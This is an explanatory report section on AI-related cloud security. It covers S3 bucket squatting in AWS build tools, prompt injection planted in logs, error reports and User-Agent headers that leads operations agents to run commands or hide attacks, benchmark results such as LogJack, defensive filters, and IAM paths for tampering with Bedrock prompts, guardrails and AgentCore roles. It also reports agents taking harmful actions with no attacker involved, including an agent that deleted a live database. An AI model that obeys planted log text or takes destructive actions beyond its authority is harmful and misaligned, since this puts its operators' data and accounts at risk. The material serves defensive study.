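A bucket can also be a risk if it belongs to the wrong person. AWS's security bulletin *CVE-2026-4269* (16 March 2026) reports a flaw of this kind in the AgentCore starter toolkit, whose broad default roles Unit 42 examined. Versions before 0.1.13 did not verify who owned an S3 bucket involved in building an agent, so an outsider might have been able to insert code during the build that would then run in the agent's runtime. The flaw affects people who used one of these versions for a build after 24 September 2025, and AWS tells them to upgrade.

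The bulletin does not describe the attack step by step, but NIST's *CVE-2026-4269* (2026), an entry in the US government's database of software flaws, lists predictable identifiers and unverified ownership as causes. S3 bucket names generally belong to whichever customer registers them first. If a tool names its buckets predictably, an attacker may be able to work out the name it will use for a particular company and register that name first. The tool then finds a bucket with the expected name and uses it, and the attacker can replace the build files there. Block Public Access in the company's own account doesn't prevent this, because the company doesn't own the bucket.

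INCIBE's *CVE-2026-4269* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates the flaw's severity at 7.5 out of 10 under the older version of the standard scoring system and 5.8 under the newer one. GitHub's *GHSA-XFHR-Q72Q-JCRJ* (2026) rates the attack as complex and dependent on an action by the victim, presumably running a build. A successful attacker, however, gains complete control over the affected agent's data and behaviour.

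The flaw could have affected more than that agent. Unit 42's chain of attacks requires control of one agent, and the flaw was a possible way to get it without a login or a malicious package. AWS does not report that anyone used the flaw.

The weakness is inherited, because any build tool could make the same mistake and the attacker's code would run even if the agent never called a model. The same weakness appeared in September 2026 in two components of AWS Security Agent, a service that uses AI to review code. According to AWS's *CVE-2026-87912 and CVE-2026-87913* (2026), the components could send a private copy of a customer's source code, including any credentials in it, to a bucket that an attacker had registered in advance. The bucket's name came from the customer's account number, which AWS describes as publicly known.

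Upgrading the Security Agent tools does not recover a bucket name that someone else has taken, so AWS recommends that customers check that the bucket belongs to their own account, or create it themselves before they first use the tools.

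## How can log entries and error messages give orders to an operations agent?

To plant a document in a knowledge base, an attacker needs write access to a bucket or another source the knowledge base reads. Getting text into a log is easier, because applications record much of what outsiders send them. Many companies now pass their logs to a language model that explains what went wrong. An operations agent also uses tools to repair the fault, so text in a log can lead to changes in the cloud account.

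### What outsiders can write in a log

When someone requests a page that doesn't exist on the shop's website, the web server records the requested address and usually the User-Agent header, a line of text in which a browser identifies itself. The visitor can put any text in either. A failed login records the username the visitor typed, and according to *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026), cloud logs also keep the file names and parameters in storage requests. Companies that set up decoys, fake resources meant to attract intruders, are even more exposed, because an intruder can write text to a decoy that accepts uploads and expect a defender to read it.

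Attackers have long tampered with logs. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, in *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"*, describe older attacks that forge or truncate entries to hide an intrusion or confuse investigators. These attacks could corrupt the record but rarely changed anything else. An engineer who found advice about a software upgrade in a User-Agent field would know that a visitor had written it, and a program that counts errors would ignore it.

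### From a request to a command

Suppose the shop adds an operations agent that can read logs and run commands in the account. An outsider's text can then reach a command in five steps:

1. A visitor requests a missing page and sends a User-Agent header that blames the error on an outdated program and recommends a replacement.
2. The web server returns an error and writes the header to its log.
3. A run of errors sets off an alert that starts the agent, or an engineer asks the agent to look into the problem.
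4. The agent's log tool returns the entry, which joins the developer's instructions in the prompt.
5. The model accepts the diagnosis and calls its command tool, and IAM checks whether the agent's role allows the command.

A visitor can put instructions in a request header without having an identity in the cloud account. The web server has to write its log and the agent has to read it, so IAM can stop the attack only when the agent tries to act on the instructions. The agent creates a new route from log to command, because an ordinary monitoring program would store the header without acting on it. If the agent's role is too broad, this route amplifies that weakness, since an outsider can now try to exploit it with a web request.

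The support assistant adds another route because its log contains the text of every ticket. Even if a ticket fails to mislead the support assistant, the operations agent may read it in the log, and the operations agent probably has the more powerful role.

### Gemini Cloud Assist

Gemini Cloud Assist, Google's assistant for Google Cloud customers, can summarise logs. Tenable's *The Trifecta* (2025) describes a test in which researchers sent a mock victim's Cloud Function a request with instructions in the User-Agent header. They imitated the punctuation that ends a field in the log, so the rest of their text seemed to come from outside the entry. When the victim asked Gemini to explain the entry, the summary included the researchers' message and a phishing link.

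Even if the victim didn't select that entry, asking which function had run most recently could lead Gemini to it. The interface shortened the prompt details, so the victim would see the planted text only after expanding them. The researchers found that outsiders could deliver such text through any internet-facing service, including load balancers and storage, and could send it to many companies at once.

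Cloud Assist could also look up a customer's resources. Tenable describes a scenario in which an attacker uses planted text to make Gemini search for IAM misconfigurations and put the results in a link, which would give the attacker a list of the account's weak points. Tenable says only that this "should be possible". The attack it demonstrated needed a person to ask for the summary and then fall for the link.

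Tenable's *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Gemini Cloud Assist Prompt Injection Vulnerability* states that the flaw was reported to Google in December 2024 and fixed in March 2025. Log summaries now show links as plain text with the full address, which makes a phishing link easier to spot but doesn't keep planted instructions out of the model's input.

OECD's *GrafanaGhost AI Vulnerability Enables Silent Data Exfiltration* (2026) describes a flaw in the AI features of Grafana, a monitoring tool, that let attackers use planted instructions to send out company data without any action by a user. Grafana has since fixed the flaw.

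### Error reports that lead to commands

Sentry collects error reports from websites and apps. Each website contains a public key that lets visitors' browsers send reports, so anyone can send a false one. SC Media's *Agentjacking attack exploits AI coding tools with fake error reports* describes how the security company Tenet used this in 2026. When a developer asked a coding agent such as Claude Code or Cursor to investigate an error, the agent fetched the false report and could treat its text as instructions to run a command on the developer's machine.

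The tool that connects the agent to Sentry only fetches reports. The agent ran the command through its separate command-line access, so someone who reviewed the Sentry tool alone would have found nothing dangerous.

TechSpective (2026) reports that agents at more than 100 organisations, including one worth about $250 billion, acted on Tenet's planted error in a controlled test. The count alone doesn't give a success rate, but it suggests that many companies' agents have the access to act on such reports and will do so.

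In August 2026, Tenet presented a variation that works even when a firewall blocks the attacker's request. According to SC Media, the attacker sends a request that Cloudflare's web firewall will reject, with instructions in the User-Agent header that look like security scanner findings. Cloudflare blocks the request and logs it. When a developer later asks an agent to review and fix errors, the agent makes a harmful change to "resolve" the finding. In Tenet's demonstration, the agent could both read Cloudflare's records and change its settings. With read access alone, it could have reported the false finding but not acted on it through Cloudflare.

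### How LogJack tested the agents

*LogJack* (Shah, April 2026) measured how often agents run commands that they find in logs. Shah wrote 42 texts and stored them in real AWS resources as application logs, error reports, build output, CloudTrail events and logs from Lambda functions. Ten were harmless. The other 32 each contained a planted command that would, for example, give a role more permissions or copy data out of the account. Six of the 32 commands would let an attacker run their own program on the machine.

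Some of the planted commands were blatant and worded as system overrides. Others read like an engineer's notes, with made-up reference numbers for company procedures. Commands in a third group were split over several lines or hidden in structured data.

The agent had three tools for reading and two for running commands. The command tools only recorded what the agent tried to run, and the conversation ended at the first dangerous command. Shah tested eight models under three versions of the developer's instructions:

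- **Active:** The agent may run commands to investigate and fix issues.
- **Passive:** The same instructions, but the agent must only report its findings and must not carry out any fix.
- **Encouraged:** The agent must use its tools and carry out any fix it identifies.

Each model had five attempts at each of the 32 planted commands, which makes 160 trials per version.

Shah reports two rates. The hijack rate is the share of trials in which the agent's first dangerous command exactly copied the planted one. The influence rate is the share in which the agent tried to run any dangerous command. The last column of the table shows in how many of 50 trials each model tried to run a dangerous command after reading harmless logs.

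| Model | Hijack rate, active | Influence rate, active | Hijack rate, passive | Dangerous commands on harmless logs, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 30.0% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 1.9% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 0% | 2% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 0.6% | 0% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 57.5% | 0% | 4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 0% | 0% |
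| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 0.6% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19.4% | 0% | 0% |

### Why a model can score 0% and 19.4%

Claude Sonnet 4.6 never copied a planted command, so its hijack rate is 0%. However, in 31 of the 160 trials (an influence rate of 19.4%), it tried to run a different command that Shah's rules classed as dangerous. Shah attributes these commands to the model's own attempts to investigate or repair the problem after reading the planted text. The model identified the injection in 115 trials, but noticing an attack did not always stop it from taking risky action.

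The influence rate is meaningful only when compared with the results for harmless logs. Sonnet 4.6 tried no dangerous commands on those, so the attack texts, or the faults described around them, probably prompted the 31 it tried in the attack trials. Claude Opus 4.6 tried dangerous commands in 15.6% of the attack trials and 18% of the harmless ones, so its influence rate gives no sign that the attacks made it more likely to try dangerous commands overall. But some attacks did work, because it copied the planted command in 8.8% of trials (its hijack rate).

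The hijack rate can also miss successful attacks. Gemini 2.5 Pro once recognised a planted command as suspicious and removed the address to which it would have sent data. It then tried to run the rest, which would have changed a setting in a production system. An attacker who only wanted the setting changed would have succeeded, but the attempt would not have counted as a hijack because the command no longer matched the original.

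Models often dismissed obvious planted commands but accepted ones that looked like routine work. GPT-4o rejected one obvious command in all five trials but ran a disguised one, which cited a made-up procedure, in all five. Devstral 2 justified running a planted command on the grounds that the logs documented the solution.

### What instructions can and can't prevent

Telling the agent not to carry out fixes cut the hijack rate to 1.9% or less for seven of the eight models, and none of the eight tried anything dangerous on harmless logs. Llama 3.3 70B still copied the planted command in 30% of trials. An instruction in the prompt also leaves the command tools in place, so the agent can still use them if the model ignores the instruction.

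More forceful instructions had mixed effects. For the six texts that would let an attacker run a program, GPT-4o complied in 22 of 30 trials under the active version and 28 of 30 under the encouraged one, while Llama's count fell from 29 to 19. Six of the eight models complied at least once under the active version, and the other two, both Claude models, did not comply under any version.

LogJack measured what the models tried to do, and no command reached IAM. An agent whose role could only read logs could not have made the planted changes to the account. Shah calls the results an upper bound for agents with more limited tools. One person wrote all the texts, and Shah did not validate the simple pattern-matching rules that classed commands as dangerous. The 160 trials used 32 texts five times each, so they are weaker evidence about other texts than trials of 160 different texts would be.

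### What the providers' filters detected

Cloud providers sell filters that scan for injected instructions before a model acts on them. Shah tested several on the 32 planted texts. Microsoft's Prompt Shield detected only the most obvious one, and Google's Model Armor detected none. Google considered the Model Armor report outside the scope of its reward programme. An open-source classifier from ProtectAI also caught one and wrongly flagged a harmless text. AWS's filter for Bedrock does not inspect the results that tools return, so it never checked the logs.

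The filters did detect the same texts without the log formatting. According to Shah, this is because such filters learn to recognise blunt orders, and timestamps, service names and error codes make the text look like ordinary operations work.

A filter may do better if its instructions are specific to logs. *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2026) presents a filter in which a model separates entries that describe an attack, such as a failed login, from entries that contain an attacker's orders, such as a failed login followed by a command to ignore previous instructions. The filter caught 94.5% of 200 hostile entries, compared with 25.0% for the same model without it, and wrongly blocked one of 1,000 ordinary log lines.

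The median delay rose from 0.31 to 14.14 seconds because a request that passes the filter takes three model calls. That delay is acceptable for an overnight review but slow for a busy log. The hostile entries were also easier to recognise than many of Shah's. Koutidis and colleagues took them from published collections of harmful requests, wrapped them in log formats, and disguised 50 of them with methods such as encoding or look-alike letters. A polite repair note with a made-up procedure number would be a harder test.

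### A false cause with a matching repair

Shah put the planted text directly in the logs. Pasquini and colleagues tested the whole attack from outside, with no knowledge of the system behind the website. Their program explored a site, listed the places where it accepted input, and sent faulty requests with planted text in the fields it could change. On a test social network, 120 requests produced 29 log entries or other records containing the text. The errors also triggered the alert that started the agent, which in these tests required more than 100 errors within a minute. An attacker can therefore both plant the text and start the agent that reads it.

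The planted text gave a plausible cause for the errors and a matching repair. The harmful repair either installed software from the attacker's source, rolled a program back to a version with known flaws, or weakened a security setting.

The tests covered three applications, two kinds of agent, two models (GPT-4o and GPT-4.1) and the three repairs. Each combination had five trials, 180 in total, and the agent adopted the attacker's repair in about 90% of them. A separate model judged whether the agent's repair matched the attacker's, and the researchers found no errors in the 20 judgements they checked by hand. A trial counted as successful if the agent recommended the repair, so the figure doesn't measure how often a company would have carried it out.

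GPT-4o adopted the planted repair in 96% of these trials, compared with its 52.5% hijack rate in LogJack. The two rates are not directly comparable, because LogJack counted only exact copies and Pasquini and colleagues accepted any equivalent repair. Their program also tailored the text to each application and caused errors that made the false explanation more believable.

When the researchers replaced the false explanation with ten familiar injection phrases, such as telling the model to ignore its instructions, every attempt failed, and in more than half the agent recognised a malicious visitor. Among existing filters, Prompt Shield and Meta's Prompt Guard 2 missed every case that used the false explanation, and a research tool called DataSentinel caught 15%.

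Requiring an engineer to approve the repair may help less than it seems. The agents often added true details to the false diagnosis, such as the exact version of the web server, which the planted text had not mentioned. An engineer who checks those details will find them correct and may trust the rest of the diagnosis.

### Misleading the analyst

An attacker can benefit even if the model has no tools. Security operations centres, the teams that watch a company's systems for attacks, use models to sort alerts and summarise incidents. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) tested whether attackers could persuade such a model not to report their attacks.

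Pandey and Bhujang generated logs of common attacks, such as attempts to run commands through a web form, and planted text in one field that the attacker controls. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini then classified each entry, summarised it or recommended a response. They tested 120 malicious entries for each combination of task, attack and defence. They counted the planted text as successful if the model called the attack harmless, left it out of the summary or advised doing nothing.

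Two methods worked in the classification task. One falsely claimed that a security administrator had approved the log entry, and the other imitated the end of the log followed by a verdict of "benign". The table shows how often each succeeded. Direct orders to ignore earlier instructions never worked in that task, and text made to look encoded never worked in any task.

| Task and planted text | Plain prompt | Fields marked as untrusted | Marked fields and keyword filter | Marked fields and fixed answers |
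|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classify, false approval | 68% | 15% | 22% | 33% |
| Classify, false end of log | 17% | 17% | 22% | 16% |
| Summarise, false approval | 49% | 44% | 35% | 24% |
| Summarise, false end of log | 96% | 75% | 27% | 38% |
| Recommend, false approval | 34% | 11% | 21% | 20% |
| Recommend, false end of log | 39% | 37% | 8% | 10% |

The margins of error are roughly 7 to 9 percentage points, so some of the differences between defences may be due to chance. Restricting the model to a fixed set of answers prevents it from repeating the attacker's wording, but the model can still choose the wrong answer after reading the false approval.

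Summaries were the easiest to manipulate and perhaps the hardest to check. The 96% are summaries that left out the attack, played it down or concluded that no action was necessary. With the plain prompt, the false end of the log never made a summary explicitly call the attack benign, so a program that searched summaries for the word "benign" would have missed almost all of them.

This weakness is new because a fixed rule that looks for traces of an attack would still find them beside the false approval. It also means an agent with read-only access can do harm. Even if the shop's operations agent is instructed only to report, it may tell the shop that nothing happened.

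### Tests on newer models

The models in all three studies are now old. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, November 2026) tested Gemini 3.1 flash-lite and Gemini 4 on alerts from a simulated company. The models decided whether to close each alert or send it to an analyst. Canale added instructions and a fake tool call to fields that an attacker could write to. These additions caused flash-lite to close one case but did not cause Gemini 4 to close any.

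Canale then used another model as an attacker, which saw only the verdict on each text it wrote before trying again. Its successful texts gave innocent explanations for suspicious activity, such as engineers having authorised a debugging program for an urgent repair. Excluding cases that it closed without any planted text, Flash-lite wrongly closed 22% on the first attempt and 56% within eight. If the attempts were independent, with the same 22% success rate, the figure within eight would be 86%. Gemini 4 closed 17% on the first attempt and no more in the next three.

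Those percentages rest on about 27 cases for flash-lite and 24 for Gemini 4, because they omit the real attacks that each model closed even when the attacker had planted nothing. Flash-lite closed 19 of 46 attacks this way, so its ordinary mistakes let through more attacks than the injected text did. Gemini 4 closed 4 of 28.

A fixed rule outside the model reduced the attacker's success rate from 56% to 30% against flash-lite and from 17% to 8% against Gemini 4. The rule let the model close an alert only if the model stated at least 90% confidence and a separate risk score was below 0.9.

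Canale's results suggest that newer models recognise orders in logs far better than they recognise lies. Telling a model to treat log fields as data doesn't help against a lie, because the model can treat a false explanation as data and still believe it. But these models judged alerts and could not run commands, so the results don't show how often Gemini 4 would carry out a repair planted in a log.

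### Removing outsiders' text from the logs

Filters can't reliably tell a true explanation from a false one, so Pasquini and colleagues tried removing text from outsiders before the agent reads it. This is practical for logs because programs write most entries in fixed formats, and an outsider usually controls only a few fields.

Before the agent goes into service, a tool called AIOpsShield sends the application faulty requests that contain a unique marker. It then searches the logs and other monitoring data for the marker to find which fields an outsider can fill. For each kind of entry it finds, a language model writes a template that identifies those fields. When the agent later asks for logs, the tool replaces the contents of those fields with labels such as "User#12". The same value always gets the same label, so the agent can still see, for example, that one visitor caused 50 errors.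 The original log stays unchanged for engineers to read.

Pasquini and colleagues repeated their attacks with AIOpsShield in place, and none succeeded. They also ran an agent, without any attack, three times on each of 12 repair and diagnosis tasks. It succeeded in 18 of 36 runs with the original logs and 17 of 36 with the cleaned ones.

These results are encouraging, but the same kind of program both planted the text and searched for the fields to clean. An attacker can still use any field the program misses. The tool may also fail on entries with no regular structure, and it does not clean text that reaches the agent through other tools.

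Cleaning the logs may hinder diagnosis more in practice than the 12 tasks suggest. The faults in those tasks were wrong network ports and missing database users, which an agent can diagnose without knowing what any visitor typed. If the shop's order form failed whenever a customer's surname contained an apostrophe, the agent would see errors from "User#12" and "User#31" but not the apostrophe in both names. An engineer would have to look at the original log to find the cause.

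## Which ordinary permissions become dangerous once an account runs an AI service?

Planted text works only if it changes what a model does. Someone with a login to the cloud account may not need to mislead a model. An employee, a contractor, a build system or a thief with their credentials can use cloud permissions on the AI service itself, for example to rewrite its instructions or replace its tools. Fewer people can do this than can send the shop a ticket, but if IAM allows the request, the attack works the first time, regardless of the wording of a prompt or the quality of the model.

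Some of these permissions existed before the AI service and now give access to more. Others were introduced with the service, and broad policies may have granted them from the start. For example, a role that an administrator allowed to perform all actions (`*`) in 2019 gained every Bedrock permission when AWS launched the service, even if nobody looked at the role again.

### XM Cyber's eight paths through Bedrock

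In an article for The Hacker News (2026), Shparaga describes eight ways XM Cyber's researchers attacked Bedrock, each starting from a permission that looks minor. In the table, "before" means before the company used Bedrock.

| Target | Permission needed | Allowed before | Allows now | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record of model conversations | Change Bedrock's logging setting, or read or delete stored logs | Read or delete ordinary files and logs | Collect prompts and replies, or delete the evidence of misuse | Amplified |
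| Knowledge base sources | Read the source bucket, or read and decrypt a stored secret | The same | The same files, plus logins to services such as SharePoint | Inherited |
| Knowledge base index | View the knowledge base's settings, with access to its credentials and network | Reach other databases whose credentials the attacker had | Control the index that the model searches | Inherited; planted instructions new |
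| An agent's settings | `bedrock:UpdateAgent` or `bedrock:CreateAgent` | Nothing | Rewrite the agent's instructions or, with a further permission, add a harmful tool | New |
| A function the agent calls | `lambda:UpdateFunctionCode` | Run code under the function's role | The same, and write the results that the model reads | Inherited; planted instructions new |
| A flow (a fixed series of steps, some using a model) | `bedrock:UpdateFlow` | Nothing | Copy data out, remove a business check or change the encryption key | Inherited |
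| Guardrails (Bedrock's content filters) | `bedrock:UpdateGuardrail` or `bedrock:DeleteGuardrail` | Nothing | Weaken or remove the filters | New |
| Shared prompts | `bedrock:UpdatePrompt` | Nothing | Change the instructions of every application that uses the prompt | New |

Flows count as inherited even though the permission is new, because someone who could edit an ordinary automated workflow could also remove a check from it. The paths come from XM Cyber's own testing, but attackers have used at least the function path in the real intrusion that Brucato and Clark reconstructed.

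### Changing a shared prompt

Bedrock lets a company keep its prompt templates in one place, where several applications fetch them by identifier. Staff can then improve the wording without releasing a new version of each application. According to Shparaga, someone with permission to update a prompt can also change how running applications behave, and monitoring for new releases will not detect the change. An application that requests a fixed version of the prompt should be unaffected until someone switches it to the altered version.

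Suppose the shop moves the assistant's instructions into a shared prompt and lets the marketing staff edit it to adjust the tone. A marketing login can't open any bucket, but whoever uses it can add an instruction telling the assistant to fetch invoices for customers who mention a certain phrase, then submit a ticket with that phrase. The attachment function's broad role lets the assistant fetch the invoices, so anyone who can edit the prompt can also read the shop's storage.

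A model that resists injected text offers little protection here, because the new instruction appears in the place reserved for the developer's instructions. The model might still refuse an obviously harmful order, but sending a customer an invoice is normal for a support assistant. This weakness is new, because an ordinary program would display or store the edited text without acting on it.

### Replacing the code behind a tool

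Permission to replace a function's code has been dangerous for as long as functions have had roles. Rhino Security Labs' *AWS IAM Privilege Escalation* includes it in a 2018 list of 21 ways to gain privileges in an AWS account.

Datadog Security Labs' *Introducing Pathfinding.cloud* (2025), which presents a public library of such methods, notes that permission to update a function is not enough on its own. The account must have a function whose role is worth using, and something must call that function. An agent can meet the last condition because it calls its tools when users ask for something, but any busy website could too, so the theft of the role's permissions is an inherited risk. In the shop, a contractor who can update the attachment function could have opened every bucket before the assistant existed.

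The agent adds a second kind of harm because whatever the function returns goes into the model's prompt. The contractor's code can therefore return instructions as well as false data, and if the assistant has other tools, the model may follow those instructions and call them.

Shparaga also describes a quieter variant that uses a Lambda layer, a package of shared code that a function loads alongside its own. XM Cyber names permission to publish a layer, but a function loads only the layers in its configuration, so the attacker would normally also need permission to change that configuration. Plerion (2026), a security company, warns that administrators underestimate this second permission because it appears to cover only settings such as time limits and memory, and notes that the layer method dates from 2019.

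### Redirecting the record of conversations

Bedrock can record the full text of what applications send to models and what the models reply. AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3* says this logging is off by default and, once on, covers all the account's calls in one region, except those through certain newer endpoints. For the shop, the record would include customers' tickets, the documents the search retrieved and the contents of any files the assistant opened.

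Someone who can read the bucket where the record goes already has all of this. Otherwise, Shparaga writes, an attacker who can change the logging setting can send future conversations to a bucket they control. But Bedrock accepts only destinations in the same account and region, so the attacker needs a bucket they can read inside the company's own account. Upwind, another security company, describes a version in which the attacker chooses a bucket in that account that is already public. The bucket's policy must also let Bedrock write to it. AWS adds that policy automatically, but only if the person changing the logging setting may edit the bucket's policy.

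An insider could meet these conditions fairly easily with a forgotten test bucket. The same permission also lets them turn on logging and start collecting conversations that the company had chosen not to keep.

Redirecting a log is an old technique, but it exposes more in an account that runs an AI service. An ordinary application's log contains what its developer chose to record, whereas the conversation log contains the entire prompt, and one setting covers every application in the region.

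Attackers seem more interested in avoiding logs than in reading them. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, describes intruders who check whether logging is on before they call models with stolen credentials, and try to disable it if it is. They do this because model access is worth money. The alliance says some attackers resell the access, and cites Sysdig's observation that costs in victims' accounts approached $100,000 a day.

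A detection rule reproduced in Detection.FYI's *AWS Bedrock Model Invocation Logging Disabled or Modified* covers both disabling and redirecting logs. Its guidance for analysts includes confirming that the organisation owns the new destination. Because AWS requires the destination to be in the same account, ownership will rarely be in doubt, and it is more useful to check who can read the bucket.

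### Guardrails from another account

Large companies usually run development and production in separate AWS accounts within one organisation. Developers get wide freedom in the development account on the assumption that mistakes there can't affect customers.

Parizer and Peleg found that guardrails can cross the boundary between accounts. In their example, the development and production accounts both have overly permissive policies, and a permissive guardrail from development replaces a secure one in production. The programme entry for their Troopers talk describes the result as access to production data from development accounts.

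To use a guardrail from another AWS account, an identity needs permission to apply it, and the guardrail's own policy must allow that identity. Someone in the development account can write the guardrail's policy, so only the production role's permissions limit which of that account's guardrails the role can use. If those permissions specify the guardrail with a wildcard, the role can use any guardrail whose policy allows it, including one that filters almost nothing. The attacker must still get the production application to use the weaker guardrail, but users can then receive personal details that the stricter one would have removed.

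Companies can close most of this gap with a feature described in AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces general availability of cross-account safeguards* (2026). An organisation's management account can now impose a guardrail on every account. When several guardrails apply, Bedrock enforces all of them, so adding a weak one does not remove any protection. The imposed guardrail belongs to the management account, so permission to update guardrails in a member account should not be enough to weaken it.

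Guardrail tampering is new under the definition used for these verdicts, because weakening the filter matters only if a model is reading or writing the text. The cross-account version comes from an older mistake, in which administrators write policies that trust every account in an organisation equally, including the ones with the weakest controls.

### A knowledge base's login to SharePoint

To read documents from a service outside AWS, a knowledge base needs a login, which AWS stores as a secret. Parizer and Peleg describe a company whose agent searches documents in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing service. The agent runs on a cluster of servers managed by Kubernetes and reaches its model through LiteLLM, a program that gives developers one interface to many models.

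Only the knowledge base's role needs the secret. Parizer and Peleg's attack starts with compromised third-party software. An intruder in the cluster then looks for any other role that can read the secret, which might be the program's own role, the role of the server the program runs on, or an unrelated role in the account. Policies that allow access to every secret are common on all of these roles.

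The damage then depends on the permissions of the application the login belongs to, which is registered in Entra, Microsoft's identity service. If an administrator let that application read every SharePoint site because this was quicker than listing the relevant ones, the intruder can read every site too, including many the assistant could not search. Shparaga adds that an attacker might use SharePoint credentials to move into Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing a company's users and computers.

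The AI service inherits this weakness, because any program that synchronises documents between two clouds needs a similar secret. A thief who has the secret can use it without querying the model. Parizer and Peleg advise explicitly denying access to such secrets.

### Attaching a stronger role to a new resource

When someone creates a Lambda function or an AgentCore interpreter, they can choose the role it runs under. To assign that role, AWS requires a separate permission, `iam:PassRole`, which lets an identity pass a role's permissions to a service. Otherwise, anyone allowed to create a function could give it an administrator's role and write code that uses the administrator's permissions.

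The check fails if the permission covers too many roles. Suppose the shop's contractor may create code interpreters, run code in them and pass any role in the account. The contractor can't open the invoices bucket, but the role for the shop's accounting interpreter can. The contractor creates a new interpreter with that role and sends it a short program that reads the invoices. IAM allows every step because the contractor may create interpreters and pass the role, and the role's trust policy admits AgentCore.

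Rhino Security Labs' list already included the same method with Lambda. Datadog Security Labs says "the exploitation is structurally the same" whether an attacker uses a server, a Lambda function, a Glue job or Bedrock. Bedrock therefore inherits an existing attack pattern, which doesn't involve a model.

An administrator who stopped contractors from creating functions and servers may not have thought to block interpreters too. Before the shop ran agents, permission to create interpreters would not have given contractors access to any role, because no role trusted AgentCore. Each agent that the shop deploys adds a role that does.

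Automated checks may miss the new route. In December 2025, Datadog's library contained 65 methods, and every open-source tool the company evaluated missed the same 27 (42%). One of the tools, PMapper, missed the code interpreter method.

### Using a resource that already has a role

A caller doesn't need `iam:PassRole` if someone else has already attached a suitable role. The contractor could send the same program to the accounting interpreter, much as a compromised agent could.

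Sonrai Security first reported this after AWS released a preview of AgentCore in July 2025, and called the result "effectively an unlogged (by default) role assumption". The first report focused on interpreters with internet access, because code needs a network connection to reach most AWS services. The company's follow-up, *Sandboxed to Compromised*, showed that the role's credentials were also exposed in the more isolated sandbox mode.

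The rule in AWS's guidance on credentials, that a role should have no more privileges than its callers, has to hold for each caller:

permissions(role) ⊆ permissions(c), for every identity c that can invoke the interpreter

The symbol ⊆ means that everything on the left is also on the right. If a wildcard lets 30 identities call the accounting interpreter, the rule allows the interpreter's role to read invoices only if all 30 may already read them. Adding a caller can only reduce what the role may safely do, so a company that wants a useful interpreter has to keep the list of callers short.

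BeyondTrust's *AWS AgentCore Privilege Escalation* extends the finding to the rest of AgentCore. The company, which sells tools for managing privileged access, found that a caller can reach the role's credentials through four kinds of resource. It credits Nigel Sood of Sonrai with independently documenting the interpreter path.

| AgentCore resource | Permissions to use an existing one | Role | Record of what the caller ran |
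|---|---|---|---|
| Runtime (hosts a customer's agent) | `InvokeAgentRuntimeCommand` | Always attached | Log that AWS creates automatically |
| Harness | `InvokeAgentRuntimeCommand` | Always attached | Log that AWS creates automatically |
| Code interpreter | `StartCodeInterpreterSession` and `InvokeCodeInterpreter` | Optional | Only if the customer sets up log delivery |
| Custom browser | `StartBrowserSession` and `ConnectBrowserAutomationStream` | Optional | None |

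`InvokeAgentRuntimeCommand` deserves the most attention because it lets its holder run commands with full control of the machine where the agent runs. These commands never pass through the agent, the model or the guardrails, so a company's instructions and filters can't stop them. Any policy with a wildcard for AgentCore actions grants this permission, as does AWS's ready-made full-access policy.

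The caller needs the resource's identifier, but anyone with permission to list resources can look it up. The command works only on agents that check callers through IAM, not on those that accept signed tokens instead. An attacker who uses an existing resource is limited to that resource's role, while one who can create a resource and pass a role can choose the most powerful role that trusts AgentCore.

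These paths are also inherited. They resemble replacing a function's code, which requires permission to change the function. Reviewers tend to recognise that permission as powerful, but the interpreter path needs only permission to run code in the interpreter, which is how people ordinarily use one.

Sonrai complained that customers could not restrict who may call an interpreter by attaching a policy to it, and had to write the restriction at the level of the whole organisation. AWS has since added such policies for agent runtimes and their endpoints, according to its *Secure multi-tenant AI agents with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore resource-based policies*.

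### What a security team would see

The default CloudTrail log records the creation of these resources but not their use. Elastic's detection rule *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Resource Created with IAM Execution Role* therefore searches every five minutes for a newly created interpreter, runtime, browser or harness with a role attached. It would flag the contractor's new interpreter, but probably also legitimate ones that colleagues set up, so an analyst has to judge whether the person should be creating these resources and whether the role fits the work.

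The rule skips resources created through CloudFormation, AWS's service for setting up infrastructure from templates, to avoid false alarms. Passing a role to CloudFormation is on Rhino Security Labs' list, so a company that uses the rule also has to watch who can deploy templates.

The rule can't detect the contractor who uses the accounting interpreter, because that attack doesn't create anything. The customer has to pay for additional logging to see the call. BeyondTrust found that even then, CloudTrail records who called which resource and when, but not the command or code.

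A companion rule, Elastic's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Execution Role Used Outside Its Runtime*, is meant to detect the next stage, when an attacker uses the stolen credentials elsewhere. CloudTrail records those requests under the role's own name, so the rule flags the use of services that the role doesn't normally use. It could catch an attacker who tried the accounting role on the shop's databases. If the attacker only read invoices, which the role does every day, the service used wouldn't be unusual.

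## What goes wrong when no attacker is involved?

The shop could lose its database backups without an attack. Suppose an employee asks the assistant to delete some duplicate photographs, and the model fills in the name of the backup bucket by mistake. The attachment function's role covers every bucket, so IAM allows the deletion, just as it would if the request came from a thief or a planted instruction.

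Models do make such mistakes. In Shah's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to run dangerous commands after reading harmless logs. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, a study by the data security company Cyera, identified 344 verified cases between September 2023 and May 2026 in which agents harmed an organisation. In 188 of them (55%), no outside attacker took part. The study started from about 7,200 public reports, so it can't show how often agents make such mistakes. Companies don't publish every accident, and nobody counts the tasks that agents finish without trouble.

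### A database that development and production shared

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit's agent, which writes and runs code from instructions in ordinary language. After nine days of work, the agent deleted the app's live database, which held 1,206 records on executives and at least 1,196 on companies, according to SaaStr.

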